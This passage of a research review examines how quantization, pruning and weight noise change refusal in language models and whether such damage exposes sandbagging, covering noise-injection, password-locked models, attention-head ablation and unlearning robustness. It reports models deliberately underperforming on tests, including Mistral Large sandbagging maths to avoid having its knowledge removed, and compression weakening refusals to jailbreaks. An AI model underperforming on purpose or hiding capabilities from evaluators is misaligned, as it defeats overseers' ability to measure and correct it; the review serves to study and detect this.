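Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested the same Llama-3.2-1B with its official template and the same software throughout. They rounded its weights to 4 bits with another method, NF4, and gave it 100 harmful prompts. The rounded model answered 5 prompts that the original had refused and refused 16 that the original had answered, so refusals rose overall. Across their six models, 4-bit rounding turned between 2 and 10 refusals per hundred prompts into answers. They cut replies off after 64 tokens and classified them by keyword search, so these figures are rough too.

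Li and colleagues did not test AWQ or GPTQ. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested both and reports that safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% under AWQ and 78.7% under GPTQ. These drops are small, given that the scores at each setting had a standard deviation of at least 3 points. Gemma-7B became very slightly safer under both methods.

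*Q-resafe* (2025) found a noticeable rise in successful attacks after compression with AWQ. But its AWQ test also changed the settings that control how randomly a model chooses each token, which can weaken refusal even without compression.

An evaluator who compares only overall refusal rates can also miss many changed answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested rounding the intermediate results a model stores while reading a text, rather than the model's weights. Mistral-7B refused 63.1% of requests at full precision and 61.9% at 4 bits. Yet the study recorded a 15.2% rate of flips from refusal to compliance, almost offset by flips in the other direction. Each flipped answer still needs checking, since some may have changed only because they were borderline.

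### Refusal after losing whole layers

Removing layers weakened refusal in all four small models that Dhoka and colleagues tested on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

A reply counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. To check this rule, one researcher labelled 240 replies without knowing which model had written them. The rule agreed with 92% of the labels and found 88% of the refusals, so it undercounts refusals slightly. An earlier version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama uses, so the team fixed it and rescored all the results. The 240 replies came from a mix of original, pruned and retrained models, so the error rate could be higher for the damaged models than for the whole sample.

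The fall in refusal is too large to dismiss as a scoring error, but the earlier results show that these models had also lost almost all their ability to do maths and call functions. The researchers did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, and models this damaged may have produced few usable answers.

One retrained model comes closer to showing weakened refusal with other abilities intact. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and a short retraining that included no safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%, and its function calling had recovered to 58% of the original score. Refusal stayed weak while function calling partly recovered, though retraining could have caused part of either change.

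### Pruning that increased refusal

Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight chat models. They put each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts, making 2,250 requests. With moderate pruning, Llama 2's refusals rose by an average of 8.5%, but at 30% its resistance fell below that of the unpruned model. Vicuna's resistance improved moderately, and Mistral's, which was the lowest to begin with, barely changed.

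Llama 2 mostly kept its general ability at 20% pruning. Its score fell from 48.3% to 47.5% on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and from 19.7% to 18.2% on school maths problems. Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning helped the model concentrate on the harmful part of the prompt. In support, they found that attention between the words of the harmful task peaked at 20% pruning, as did refusals.

Another possible explanation is that pruning made the model worse at playing a character or following elaborate instructions, which many of these jailbreaks require. None of the benchmarks measured instruction following directly, so the steady scores don't rule this out.

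The effect was also much weaker on other prompts. When the team put a standard collection of harmful requests into the same jailbreaks, Llama 2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 after 20% pruning. An automated attack on ten requests succeeded four times against the original model, never at 30% pruning, and four times at 40%. With so few trials, the dip at 30% could easily be luck.

These results complicate a compression test that uses jailbreaks. Compression could weaken both the model's refusal training and its ability to follow the jailbreak, in which case the refusal rate might not change.

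### The refusal direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili looked inside Llama 2 and Llama 3 to see whether compression destroys the mechanism behind refusal. They calculated the refusal direction at a given layer and position in the text as

r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless ones

To test whether a model needs this direction to refuse, they removed it from the model's internal activity x:

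x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. After this change, the compressed models answered far more harmful requests. Adding r to their activity on harmless requests made them refuse those. A single direction therefore still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested.

Quantization barely changed the refusal direction, whose similarity to the original stayed at about 0.99 under 8-bit rounding and AWQ. After Chhabra and Khalili pruned half the weights, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. They conclude that this shift explains why pruned models lose more safety than quantized ones, but their results for pruned Llama 2 only partly support that. In the table, an attack counts as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase, and a suffix attack adds text designed to defeat refusal.

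| Version of Llama 2 | Similarity of refusal direction | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Pruned by size | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |

The direction moved about as far in the first pruned model as in the last, but the rate on plain requests barely changed in one and nearly quadrupled in the other. The model calibrated on refusals also resisted suffixes better than the one calibrated on general instructions, even though its direction had moved further.

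A repair experiment gives more direct evidence that the shift matters. When the researchers strengthened the original direction in one layer of the pruned models, the success rates of most attacks fell, by up to 41% in relative terms. The direction evidently contributes to refusal, but its angle doesn't reliably predict how often a model will refuse. If rounding caused the drops in refusal in Kadadekar's results, they also suggest that the angle is an unreliable predictor, because the direction barely changed in those models.

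The 60% for the model pruned by size is also weak evidence of capability. That model scored 54%, barely better than guessing, on a two-option test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some of its answers counted as successful may have been nonsense.

### What an answer has to contain

When a compressed model refuses less often, its propensity has changed, so any evidence of capability has to come from the answers themselves. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100 requests that each require specialist knowledge, and two compression methods produce versions A and B of it.

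| Model | Refusals | Useless answers | Competent answers | Compliance by refusal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 4 | 6 | 10% |
| Version A | 40 | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| Version B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% |

Compressed models A and B each refuse 50 fewer requests than the original, so a program that counts only refusals gives them the same result. But A gives no additional competent answers, so its drop in refusals reveals no new capability. B gives 34 more competent answers than the original. If the grading is sound and the increase isn't due to chance, the original model probably had most of the knowledge behind those answers, since rounding its weights doesn't add knowledge of the subject.

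Comparing only the answers each model gave would be misleading. The original answered ten requests, 60% of them competently, while A answered sixty, 10% of them competently. A's lower rate could mean that compression damaged its knowledge, or that the requests the original refused were already harder for the original. Counting competent answers out of all 100 requests avoids this ambiguity.

Useless answers are common enough to affect results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs* sorted replies into safe, unsafe and invalid. When AWQ lowered the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B by 2.6 points, unsafe replies rose by 1.5 points and invalid ones by 1.3. Counting only refusals could have treated both the unsafe and the invalid replies as compliance. Hasan and colleagues had a judge label each reply as refused, incomplete or correct, where "incomplete" included irrelevant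 and wrong answers. But they counted incomplete and correct replies together as successful jailbreaks, which discarded the distinction needed to measure capability.

Keyword searches can also misclassify an answer as a refusal. Li and colleagues counted any reply containing words such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, which would include competent answers with safety warnings.

Even a competent answer from a compressed model may show nothing new about its abilities. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a small Qwen model at full precision refused to write a phishing email, but the 4-bit version wrote one. That change matters to anyone deploying the model, but an evaluator could have asked for a legitimate email to bank customers and learned that the model can write a persuasive one. When a request depends on specialist knowledge, a grader needs to check the facts and steps, because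 a damaged model can still write fluent instructions that wouldn't work.

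## Random weight noise as a test for sandbagging

The main attempts to expose sandbagging by damaging a model's weights have added random noise rather than rounding or pruning the weights. Adding noise doesn't make a model cheaper to run, but it does much the same kind of damage as rounding.

### Rounding error as noise

Rounding with a step size of Δ gives each weight an error with a standard deviation of about Δ/√12. The table shows this standard deviation for a group of weights whose largest value is 0.1.

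| Bits per weight | Step size | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 6 | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.0063 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0072 |

The main noise experiments used standard deviations from 0 to 0.01, a range that covers every row.

Rounding a model to 4 bits by a fixed rule always gives the same model, so an evaluator gets one result and can't tell whether it was a fluke. With random noise, the evaluator can make many different versions of the model and test each one. If one version in five regains a hidden skill, the evaluator has a good chance of seeing it, whereas a single rounding might miss it.

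Unlike rounding, noise can't cancel a small fine-tuning change, so it can only bring a skill back by breaking whatever suppresses it.

### Models told to fail

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, published the main study in December 2024 and later expanded it to eight models. They added a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and tested the model at each step. Beyond 0.01, the models became incoherent. One test consisted of five such sweeps, each with fresh noise, and produced an improvement ratio:

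φ = m / b

Here b is the score without noise and m is the best score that any noisy copy of the model reached.

Most of the models sandbagged because they were prompted to. On multiple-choice tests, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were given instructions to get about three quarters of the answers wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3 models were given instructions to get the "vast majority" wrong, for the sake of humanity's future. The baseline was the same model prompted to answer accurately.

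Two other models were password-locked, and honest when the prompt contained the password. The table shows a selection of the ratios.

| Model | Test | Honest | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Phi-3-medium | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | School science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | School maths | 1.14 | 1.80 |
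| Mistral-7B | School maths | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | School science | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, password-locked | School maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The sandbagging ratio was higher than the honest ratio in every combination tested. A small classifier given only the ratio correctly labelled 96% of the results from models it had not been trained on. A single sweep was less reliable. On average, the ratio from one sandbagging sweep exceeded the highest honest ratio for the same model and test 82% of the time, but only 58% of the time on maths.

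When the instruction to fail is in the prompt, the model has exactly the same weights as the honest model, so noise must be interfering with how it follows the instruction. This is plausible because the model has to remember the instruction, work out the right answer and then choose another one. Compression often damages instruction following too. Tice and colleagues also tested prompts that differed only in a number, which capped the percentage of answers Llama-3-8B should get right. The model normally scored about 75%, and noise raised its score by more than 10% whenever the cap was below 70%.

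Rounding the weights once may not have the same effect as adding noise. For Llama-3-8B on the MMLU exam questions, the best noise level was 0.0012, which is between the rounding errors for 5 and 6 bits in the example above. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, ran the same model in a format of about 5.5 bits, and its accuracy still fell from 38.0% to 21.7% when the prompt told it to sandbag. Cacioli didn't test the full-precision model, so rounding may have weakened the sandbagging somewhat. That format also probably causes smaller errors than the example because each small block of weights has its own step size. Tice and colleagues' 70-billion-weight Llama was also quantized, and it sandbagged until they added noise.

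### The password-locked models

The two locked models resemble safety-trained models more closely, because fine-tuning had put the suppression into their weights. Their high ratios are encouraging but don't show how well the models performed, since a ratio of 5 could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. The DeepSeek figure also varied a lot between repeats, with a standard error of 1.67.

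For these models, Tice and colleagues used a faster kind of noise, made by multiplying two thin random matrices. They matched its size to that of ordinary noise using a formula that rests partly on an assumption, and checked the match on one model. Taken literally, the formula gives each weight eight times the stated amount of noise, so the stated levels can't be converted into bits with the table above.

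Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) added noise to two password-locked Mistral models and reached only about 16% accuracy.

### Mistral Large and the 5% threshold

One experiment gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, a reason to do badly on school maths problems without telling it to. The prompt asked for its "absolute maximum capabilities", but the model then saw a file containing a developer's note. According to the note, if the model scored above 5% on arithmetic, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of the subject. The experimenters wrote the step of opening the file into the transcript themselves, so the model saw the note every time.

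Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 problems. After Tice and colleagues added random noise to its weights, two of the noised copies solved all 30. In a control version, the prompt included a note threatening more training if the model scored below 95%. The score with noise was then 1.075 times the score without it, so the score without noise was at most 93%.

With only 30 problems, luck has to be ruled out as an explanation for the perfect scores. If the model's true accuracy was two thirds, it would solve all 30 in about one run in 190,000, so a perfect score would be very unlikely even in 500 runs. But 30 problems give only a rough measure of accuracy. If the model's true accuracy was 80%, it would solve 20 or fewer about 6% of the time, and 500 runs would include at least two perfect scores about 13% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation because it would require both.

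The transcripts weaken it further. In one wrong answer, the model wrote that it needed to stay under the threshold, so it would answer incorrectly. The two perfect copies never mentioned the note.

The most realistic case in the study depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The prompt told Mistral Large to think about the consequences of its actions and mentioned that someone was monitoring its answers. When the researchers deleted the phrase about monitoring, the model returned to full performance without any added noise.

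### A ratio of ten

The largest ratio, 10.29, came from Phi-3-medium on four-option science questions. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model must have scored 9.7% or less before noise was added. If noise had wiped out both the instruction and the model's knowledge of science, the model would have scored about 25% by guessing, and the ratio would still have been above 2.5.

The same model's ratio of 2.58 on hazardous knowledge could be an example of this. If it also started at 10% there, a best score of 26% would produce that ratio. The paper's results table doesn't list the starting scores, so we can't tell from the ratio alone whether noise revealed any hazardous knowledge.

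The scores on the science questions can be worked out from the published ratios. The small version of this test that the researchers used normally has 100 questions. If Phi-3-medium's starting score was the same in all five repeats, only a score of 7 correct answers without noise fits its ratio, and its average best score with noise was then 72. The same reasoning gives 19 and 52 for the 70-billion-weight Llama. Both best scores are far above guessing, so noise did bring back real knowledge. But Phi-3-medium would have got a quarter of the questions right by guessing, and that alone would have given a ratio of 3.6.

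A model that scores 7% on a four-option test must know many of the answers, because it couldn't avoid them so consistently otherwise. Someone guessing on 100 questions would get 7 or fewer right about three times in a million. Cacioli describes how forensic psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss. The reasoning only works if the model gives a valid letter each time, since a model that refuses or writes nonsense can also score close to zero. If it does, an evaluator can detect the sandbagging without adding noise, though noise might still help show how much the model knows.

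Sandbagging models don't always score below chance. Cacioli's questions had ten options, so guessing would give a score of 10%, and Llama-3-8B scored well above that when sandbagging, at 21.7%. In an earlier pilot with the same three models, none of the 12 sets of results was significantly below chance.

Llama-3-8B seemed to fail more crudely, by favouring certain letters. When told to sandbag, it chose option E about half the time. When Cacioli rotated the options to move the right answer to a different letter, the model's overall preference for E barely changed. It scored 72% when the right answer was E and 4% when it was A. The instruction had little effect on the other two models, so this is evidence about one model and one prompt, but it shows that a model can underperform without avoiding the right answers one by one.

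The maths results don't have this problem, because the model has to produce a number and a guess is almost never right. Noise nearly doubled the maths scores of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. These ratios are much smaller than 10.29, but they are better evidence that noise can restore a suppressed skill.

### The best of 500 runs

The ratio compares one starting score with the best of about 500 scores from noised copies of the model, taken at 100 noise levels in each of five sweeps. Some of those copies will do well by luck. This is probably partly why honest models also had ratios above 1, up to 1.14 for Llama-3-8B on maths.

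How much luck can add depends on the starting score. An honest model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, however many times the evaluator tries. A model that knows nothing has far more room. Suppose it guesses on a four-option test, and each noisy copy guesses afresh. A rough calculation gives these best scores:

| Questions | Best of 5 runs | Best of 500 runs | Ratio after 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
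| 100 | 30% | 38% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 27% | 29% | 1.2 |

These figures are somewhat high because slightly noisy copies of the same model tend to give the same answers. Even so, a ratio of 1.5 would be higher than several of the sandbagging ratios in the study. The prompt asked Llama-3-8B to get about 25% of its answers right, the same score expected from guessing. If it did score 25%, its ratio of 1.45 on MMLU would mean a best score of only 36%, which a model guessing at random might reach on a test of 100 questions.

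Tice and colleagues argue that the rises are distinctive enough that an evaluator doesn't need an honest model for comparison. Their evidence doesn't support this for low-scoring models. All their honest comparisons were the same models doing their best, which left less room for a high ratio. In practice, an evaluator sees a low score and wants to know whether the model is weak or sandbagging. The study didn't include an honestly weak model, so it doesn't show what ratio to expect from one.

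The inflation is limited because picking one noisy copy out of 500 conveys at most 9 bits of information, which is too little to teach a model chemistry. The search can only find a copy that scored well by luck, and most of that gain would disappear if the copy were retested on new questions.

### Noise in the auditing study

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried the method in their December 2025 auditing study, after the blind part had ended and they already knew which models were sandbagging. They used the faster kind of noise and took the best score across all levels and draws. On models prompted to fail, they saw ratios of about 2, similar to what Tice and colleagues had found.

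The ratios were far lower for Cedar and Oak, the two password-locked models. They averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied widely, by 0.116 and 0.076 respectively. If those are standard deviations and the ratios follow a normal distribution, a sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than an ordinary one only about two-thirds of the time. Noise also raised both models' scores when they had the password, so that nothing was locked.

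The average is low partly because these models had little hidden capability to recover. Cedar scored 75% on a set of reasoning problems without the password and 90% with it, so a complete recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.20. The best noisy copy reached about 1.25, so it did at least as well as the unlocked model, even though its ratio is far below Phi-3-medium's 10.29. On the tasks where Cedar had more hidden capability, a complete recovery would have given up to 1.87, and the average of 1.094 suggests that noise usually fell well short of that.

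The more serious problem is that noise also brought back abilities that nobody had hidden. Before Taylor and colleagues trained it to sandbag, the model that became Oak never lost at tic-tac-toe in their test. Afterwards, it succeeded only 37% of the time, and 39% with the password. The training had apparently damaged its play by accident, yet noise still greatly improved it.

This pattern seems to be general, since models that had fallen further below their original score on a task tended to have higher ratios, with a correlation of 0.74. The trend was about the same with and without the password. Some of this correlation arises automatically, because a low score before noise is added increases both the apparent fall and the ratio. But there was no sign that noise affects deliberate underperformance differently from accidental damage.

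An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do would like to find any ability that ordinary testing missed, and the reason it was missed may not matter much. The reason matters a great deal to someone who wants to accuse a developer or a model of hiding something.

Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile abilities, which noise could destroy before it disrupts the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues saw performance rise on some multi-step tasks, though the results were less clear than on simple questions. Testing long tasks this way also takes a lot of compute, because each noise level and each random draw needs its own run.

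### Training on one correct answer

Taylor and colleagues had far more success with ordinary training. For each task, they found a problem that Claude Opus 4 consistently solved and the model under test consistently failed. They trained the model on that single solution up to 64 times, tested it at several points during training and kept the best result. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model and task | Before training | With the password | After training on one example |
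|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning problems | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Honest Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning problems | 61% | – | 71% |
| Honest Baobab, graduate-level science | 55% | – | 65% |
| Honest Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28% | – | 98% |
| Honest Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | – | 59% |

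Every sandbagged score rose to at least the level the password unlocked. No noise experiment was nearly as consistent. But some honest models also improved by 10 points or more, so a rise of that size doesn't show that a model was sandbagging.

In the tic-tac-toe test, training could clearly teach a model to win. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the one it had trained on. Oak's result is harder to interpret. Training raised its hacking score by 36 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 23 points might come from damage that the training repaired, or from something new that the model learned from the example.

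Adding random noise to a model's weights gives it no solutions to copy, but often fails to restore a skill that training on one correct example would bring back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct examples to remove any sandbagging before they measure its capabilities, whether or not they can prove that it was sandbagging. This training requires at least one good answer, which an evaluator may not have for open-ended research or for a dangerous task that no one is willing to demonstrate.

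## When compression shows nothing

If a model's score stays low after compression, the model may lack the capability, or the test may have failed to expose it. Compression can destroy the capability before it breaks the suppression. The suppression can also survive because it is widespread or robust, or because compression damages parts of the model that have little to do with the suppression.

### The skill breaks first

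In one experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. It still scored 49%. Adding random noise to its weights lowered the average score to 42%, but fine-tuning it on four correct examples raised the score to between 54% and 57%. Four examples could hardly have taught the model much about biological weapons or hacking, so the instruction had probably hidden at least a few points' worth of its knowledge.

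The noise results varied by about 7 points from run to run, so the drop may be due to chance. Either way, an evaluator who relied on noise would have seen no rise and might have concluded that the score reflected the model's full ability.

### Unlearning designed to survive rounding

After Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding restored unlearned text, they tried to prevent this by changing the weights more. They raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001. To limit the damage, they updated only the modules (such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks) most relevant to the text the model had to forget. They scored each module by

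s = ‖∇L_forget‖

which measures how strongly the forgetting loss responds to that module's weights. They then updated the top 1% to 10% and left the rest alone. They call the method SURE, and combined it with four of their earlier unlearning methods. The table gives scores on the Harry Potter test after 4-bit rounding.

| Unlearning method | Copying: without SURE | Copying: with SURE | Forgotten facts: without | Forgotten facts: with | Retained facts: without | Retained facts: with |
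|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain set | 17.9 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 4.8 | 51.9 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 75.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 35.5 |
| NPO, retain set | 66.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 53.2 | 43.2 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 70.9 | 16.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

SURE was very effective at keeping the novels' wording from returning, but less effective with facts about them. The last model in the table had forgotten only some of the facts, scoring 37.8 before rounding, compared with 59.4 for the original model. After rounding, it scored 36.9 and the original scored 36.8, so the unlearning no longer made any difference on this measure. The result for NPO with the retain set is more convincing, because its score of 24.4 nearly matches the 24.1 of a rounded model that was never taught the novels.

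This protection lowered scores by 6 to 16 points on the facts the models were meant to keep. The trivia score of the gradient-ascent model with the retain set also fell from 6.7 to zero. The MMLU exam questions could not have revealed much further damage to the Harry Potter models, because the original scored only 28.7%, close to guessing. The original news model scored 41.5% on MMLU, while NPO with the retain set scored 44.4% without SURE and 35.1% with it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

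QUAIL, from Mishra and Mehreen, is meant to keep the unlearned model's outputs away from the original's. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score. If z is the original model's score for a token and z′ is the unlearned model's, QUAIL adds the penalty

(1/K) · Σ max(0, ½ − |z′ − z|)

where the sum runs over all K tokens. The penalty disappears once every score has moved by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen argue that such a shift requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding.

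The argument has two gaps. Adding 0.5 to every score would remove the penalty without changing any probability, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Many tiny weight changes can also add up to a large change in output. In the earlier example of a neuron with 4,096 inputs, shifts of 0.0001 per weight changed its output by 0.41.

Mishra and Mehreen's results contradict their claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits. After rounding, the models trained with ten QUAIL settings scored between 47.4 and 53.1 on news facts they were meant to forget, compared with 49.5 without QUAIL and 54.4 for the rounded original. With one setting that they single out for keeping the model useful, the model scored 54.7 on these facts even before rounding, so it had forgotten little. They measured how well the models retained other news, but not whether QUAIL harmed their general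 ability.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's internal activity. To find where the model retrieves facts, they corrupted its input, restored one component's activity at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then chose four neighbouring layers and trained one weight matrix in each, which pushed the model's activity on the unwanted text away from its original direction.

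They protected other knowledge by filtering the updates. If x is the signal that reaches a weight matrix W when the model reads text it should retain, and an update D satisfies xD = 0, then

x(W + D) = xW

so the update has no effect on that text. In practice they allowed small effects, because wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap too much for a strict rule to leave room for unlearning.

The results were much better than QUAIL's. For the open model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.8% to 29.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. MMLU fell more for Qwen3-8B, from 73.0% to 68.9%. It also fell more for Zephyr, to 54.5%, when the text to be retained was harmless material close to the hazardous subjects. Fang and colleagues report no evident recovery of knowledge after rounding to 8 or 4 bits.

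One result from Fang and colleagues still suggests suppression. Their unlearned model scored 0.3 on the forgotten news facts, while a model never trained on those articles scored 33.3. Unlearning aims to match the never-trained model, although Fang and colleagues count any score below that model's as complete forgetting. The unlearned model did far worse than that model on the forgotten news but still scored 53.1 on the retained news, which suggests that it still distinguished between them.

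Making unlearning robust to one kind of disturbance may not protect it from another. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training so that it learns to resist such changes. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits still raised its score on Harry Potter facts it had been trained to forget from zero to 27.4, and its copying score from 11.7 to 43.0.

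### What retraining recovers

If unlearned knowledge doesn't reappear after 4-bit rounding, that is weak evidence that it is gone, since retraining may still bring it back. None of the papers on SURE, QUAIL and KUDA reports a retraining test. Fang and colleagues tried to detect traces of the training text, to recover answers by emphasizing key words in the prompt, and to restore knowledge by rounding. Yet they note that retraining can restore unlearned information, even when the retraining text comes only from the retain set.

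Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning, but their models may have been learning the subject from scratch. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then testing them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. If a model had unlearned a thousand unrelated dates, for example, teaching it half of them would give it no information about the rest.

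For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The retraining examples didn't contain the answers to the test, so most of the supposedly removed knowledge must still have been in the weights. The experiments didn't cover SURE or KUDA, so the 88% is not an estimate for those methods, but it shows why they need to be tested with retraining too.

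Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may look more robust when the target knowledge was added by fine-tuning after pretraining. SURE and KUDA were tested on knowledge of this kind, drawn from novels and news articles. The hazardous knowledge in Fang and colleagues' other tests came from pretraining, so retraining those models would be especially informative.

### Finding the right attention heads

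Random noise and untargeted pruning affect the whole model. If suppression depends on a small group of components, the damage may disrupt the skill without disrupting that group enough to end the suppression. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for such a group among the attention heads of four open models with 20 to 70 billion weights, which they prompted to answer either correctly or wrongly.

They gave each model the same 400 exam questions under both prompts and recorded every head's output just before the answer. For each pair of heads, they then measured how strongly the outputs varied together from question to question:

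S = −½ · Σ log(1 − ρ²)

Each ρ is a correlation between patterns in the two heads' outputs. A single correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to S, and one of 0.9 adds 0.83, so strong relationships count for much more. The researchers treated the top 25% of pairs as linked and sorted the heads into communities, groups whose activity was closely related when the model answered honestly.

When a model sandbagged, its heads had fewer links within their own communities. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head had links within its community to 7.0% of all other heads when the model was honest and to 5.9% when it sandbagged. The average fell by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming communities. Rewording the honest prompt never changed it by more than 0.24 points.

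The researchers then selected the heads that had lost the most links, taking heads from each community in proportion to its size so that one large community could not dominate. They set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. This resembles pruning attention heads, but it affects only one position in the text and leaves the weights unchanged.

They compared the selected heads with three kinds of random selection, each of the same size and averaged over 20 draws:

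- heads from anywhere in the model, to check whether removing any heads would help
- heads from the same layers, to check whether finding the right layers was enough
- heads with a similar number of links, to check whether well-connected heads were special in general

Removing the selected heads recovered more of the hidden ability than the average of every control in all 16 combinations. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. The table shows how accurate two of the models were when told to fail, before and after the selected heads were removed.

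| Model and test | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, exam questions | 24.3% | 22.4% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-24B, hazardous knowledge | 24.8% | 22.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, exam questions | 27.3% | 27.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, hazardous knowledge | 30.3% | 28.1% | 61.3% |

The gain was smaller for Mistral-24B on all 13,228 MMLU questions. Three methods of selecting heads, each using a different measure of similarity between them, raised accuracy by 12 to 18 points. Selecting random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

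Random heads matched for layer and output strength did not produce the same recovery, which ruled out unusually strong or weak outputs as the explanation. In Willow, a model that other researchers had trained to sandbag, removing heads chosen by the change in their links gave 87% accuracy, while removing the same number chosen by the change in their activity gave only 37%. A search that looks reasonable can therefore miss a hidden capability.

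### Password-locked Mistral models

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models, one built on a base model and the other on a version trained to follow instructions. For these they went beyond removing heads. They replaced each selected head's output z with

z′ = g·z + u(vᵀz)

and trained the values g, u and v on correct answers. Because g and u start at zero, training begins with the head removed and adjusts from there. The table compares this with other methods. Light fine-tuning here means LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

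| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Light fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Training the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Supplying the start of an answer | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Training the selected heads worked far better than noise and gave much more consistent results than fine-tuning. But the prompting methods at the bottom did just as well without access to the weights. An evaluator who tried only noise would have missed knowledge that a simple prompt could reveal.

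The head selection also relied on one of those prompts. To compare honest and sandbagging behaviour without the password, the researchers gave the locked model the start of an answer and used it in place of an honest model. That substitute already scored 50% to 57%, so the method could use a lot of the hidden ability as a guide.

### Why noise did better in earlier work

Tice and colleagues reported a ratio of 3.12 for noise added to a password-locked Mistral model, which seems hard to reconcile with the 16% accuracy here. This is partly because they took the best score from about 500 noisy copies, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues averaged five runs.

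When told to fail, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on school science questions. With noise added, it averaged 30% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Because scores can't be negative, at least one run must have reached 54%. Reporting only the best run would make noise look very effective, even though the average suggests that it often fails.

Luck between runs explains less about the locked Mistral models' scores, which varied so little that none of the five runs on either model could have exceeded 21%. The noise level may have been wrong, since Niyigaba and colleagues tuned it on a separate set of exam questions, whereas Tice and colleagues chose the best level on the test itself. The two teams may also have used models with different locks, and a ratio of 3.12 doesn't necessarily mean a high score.

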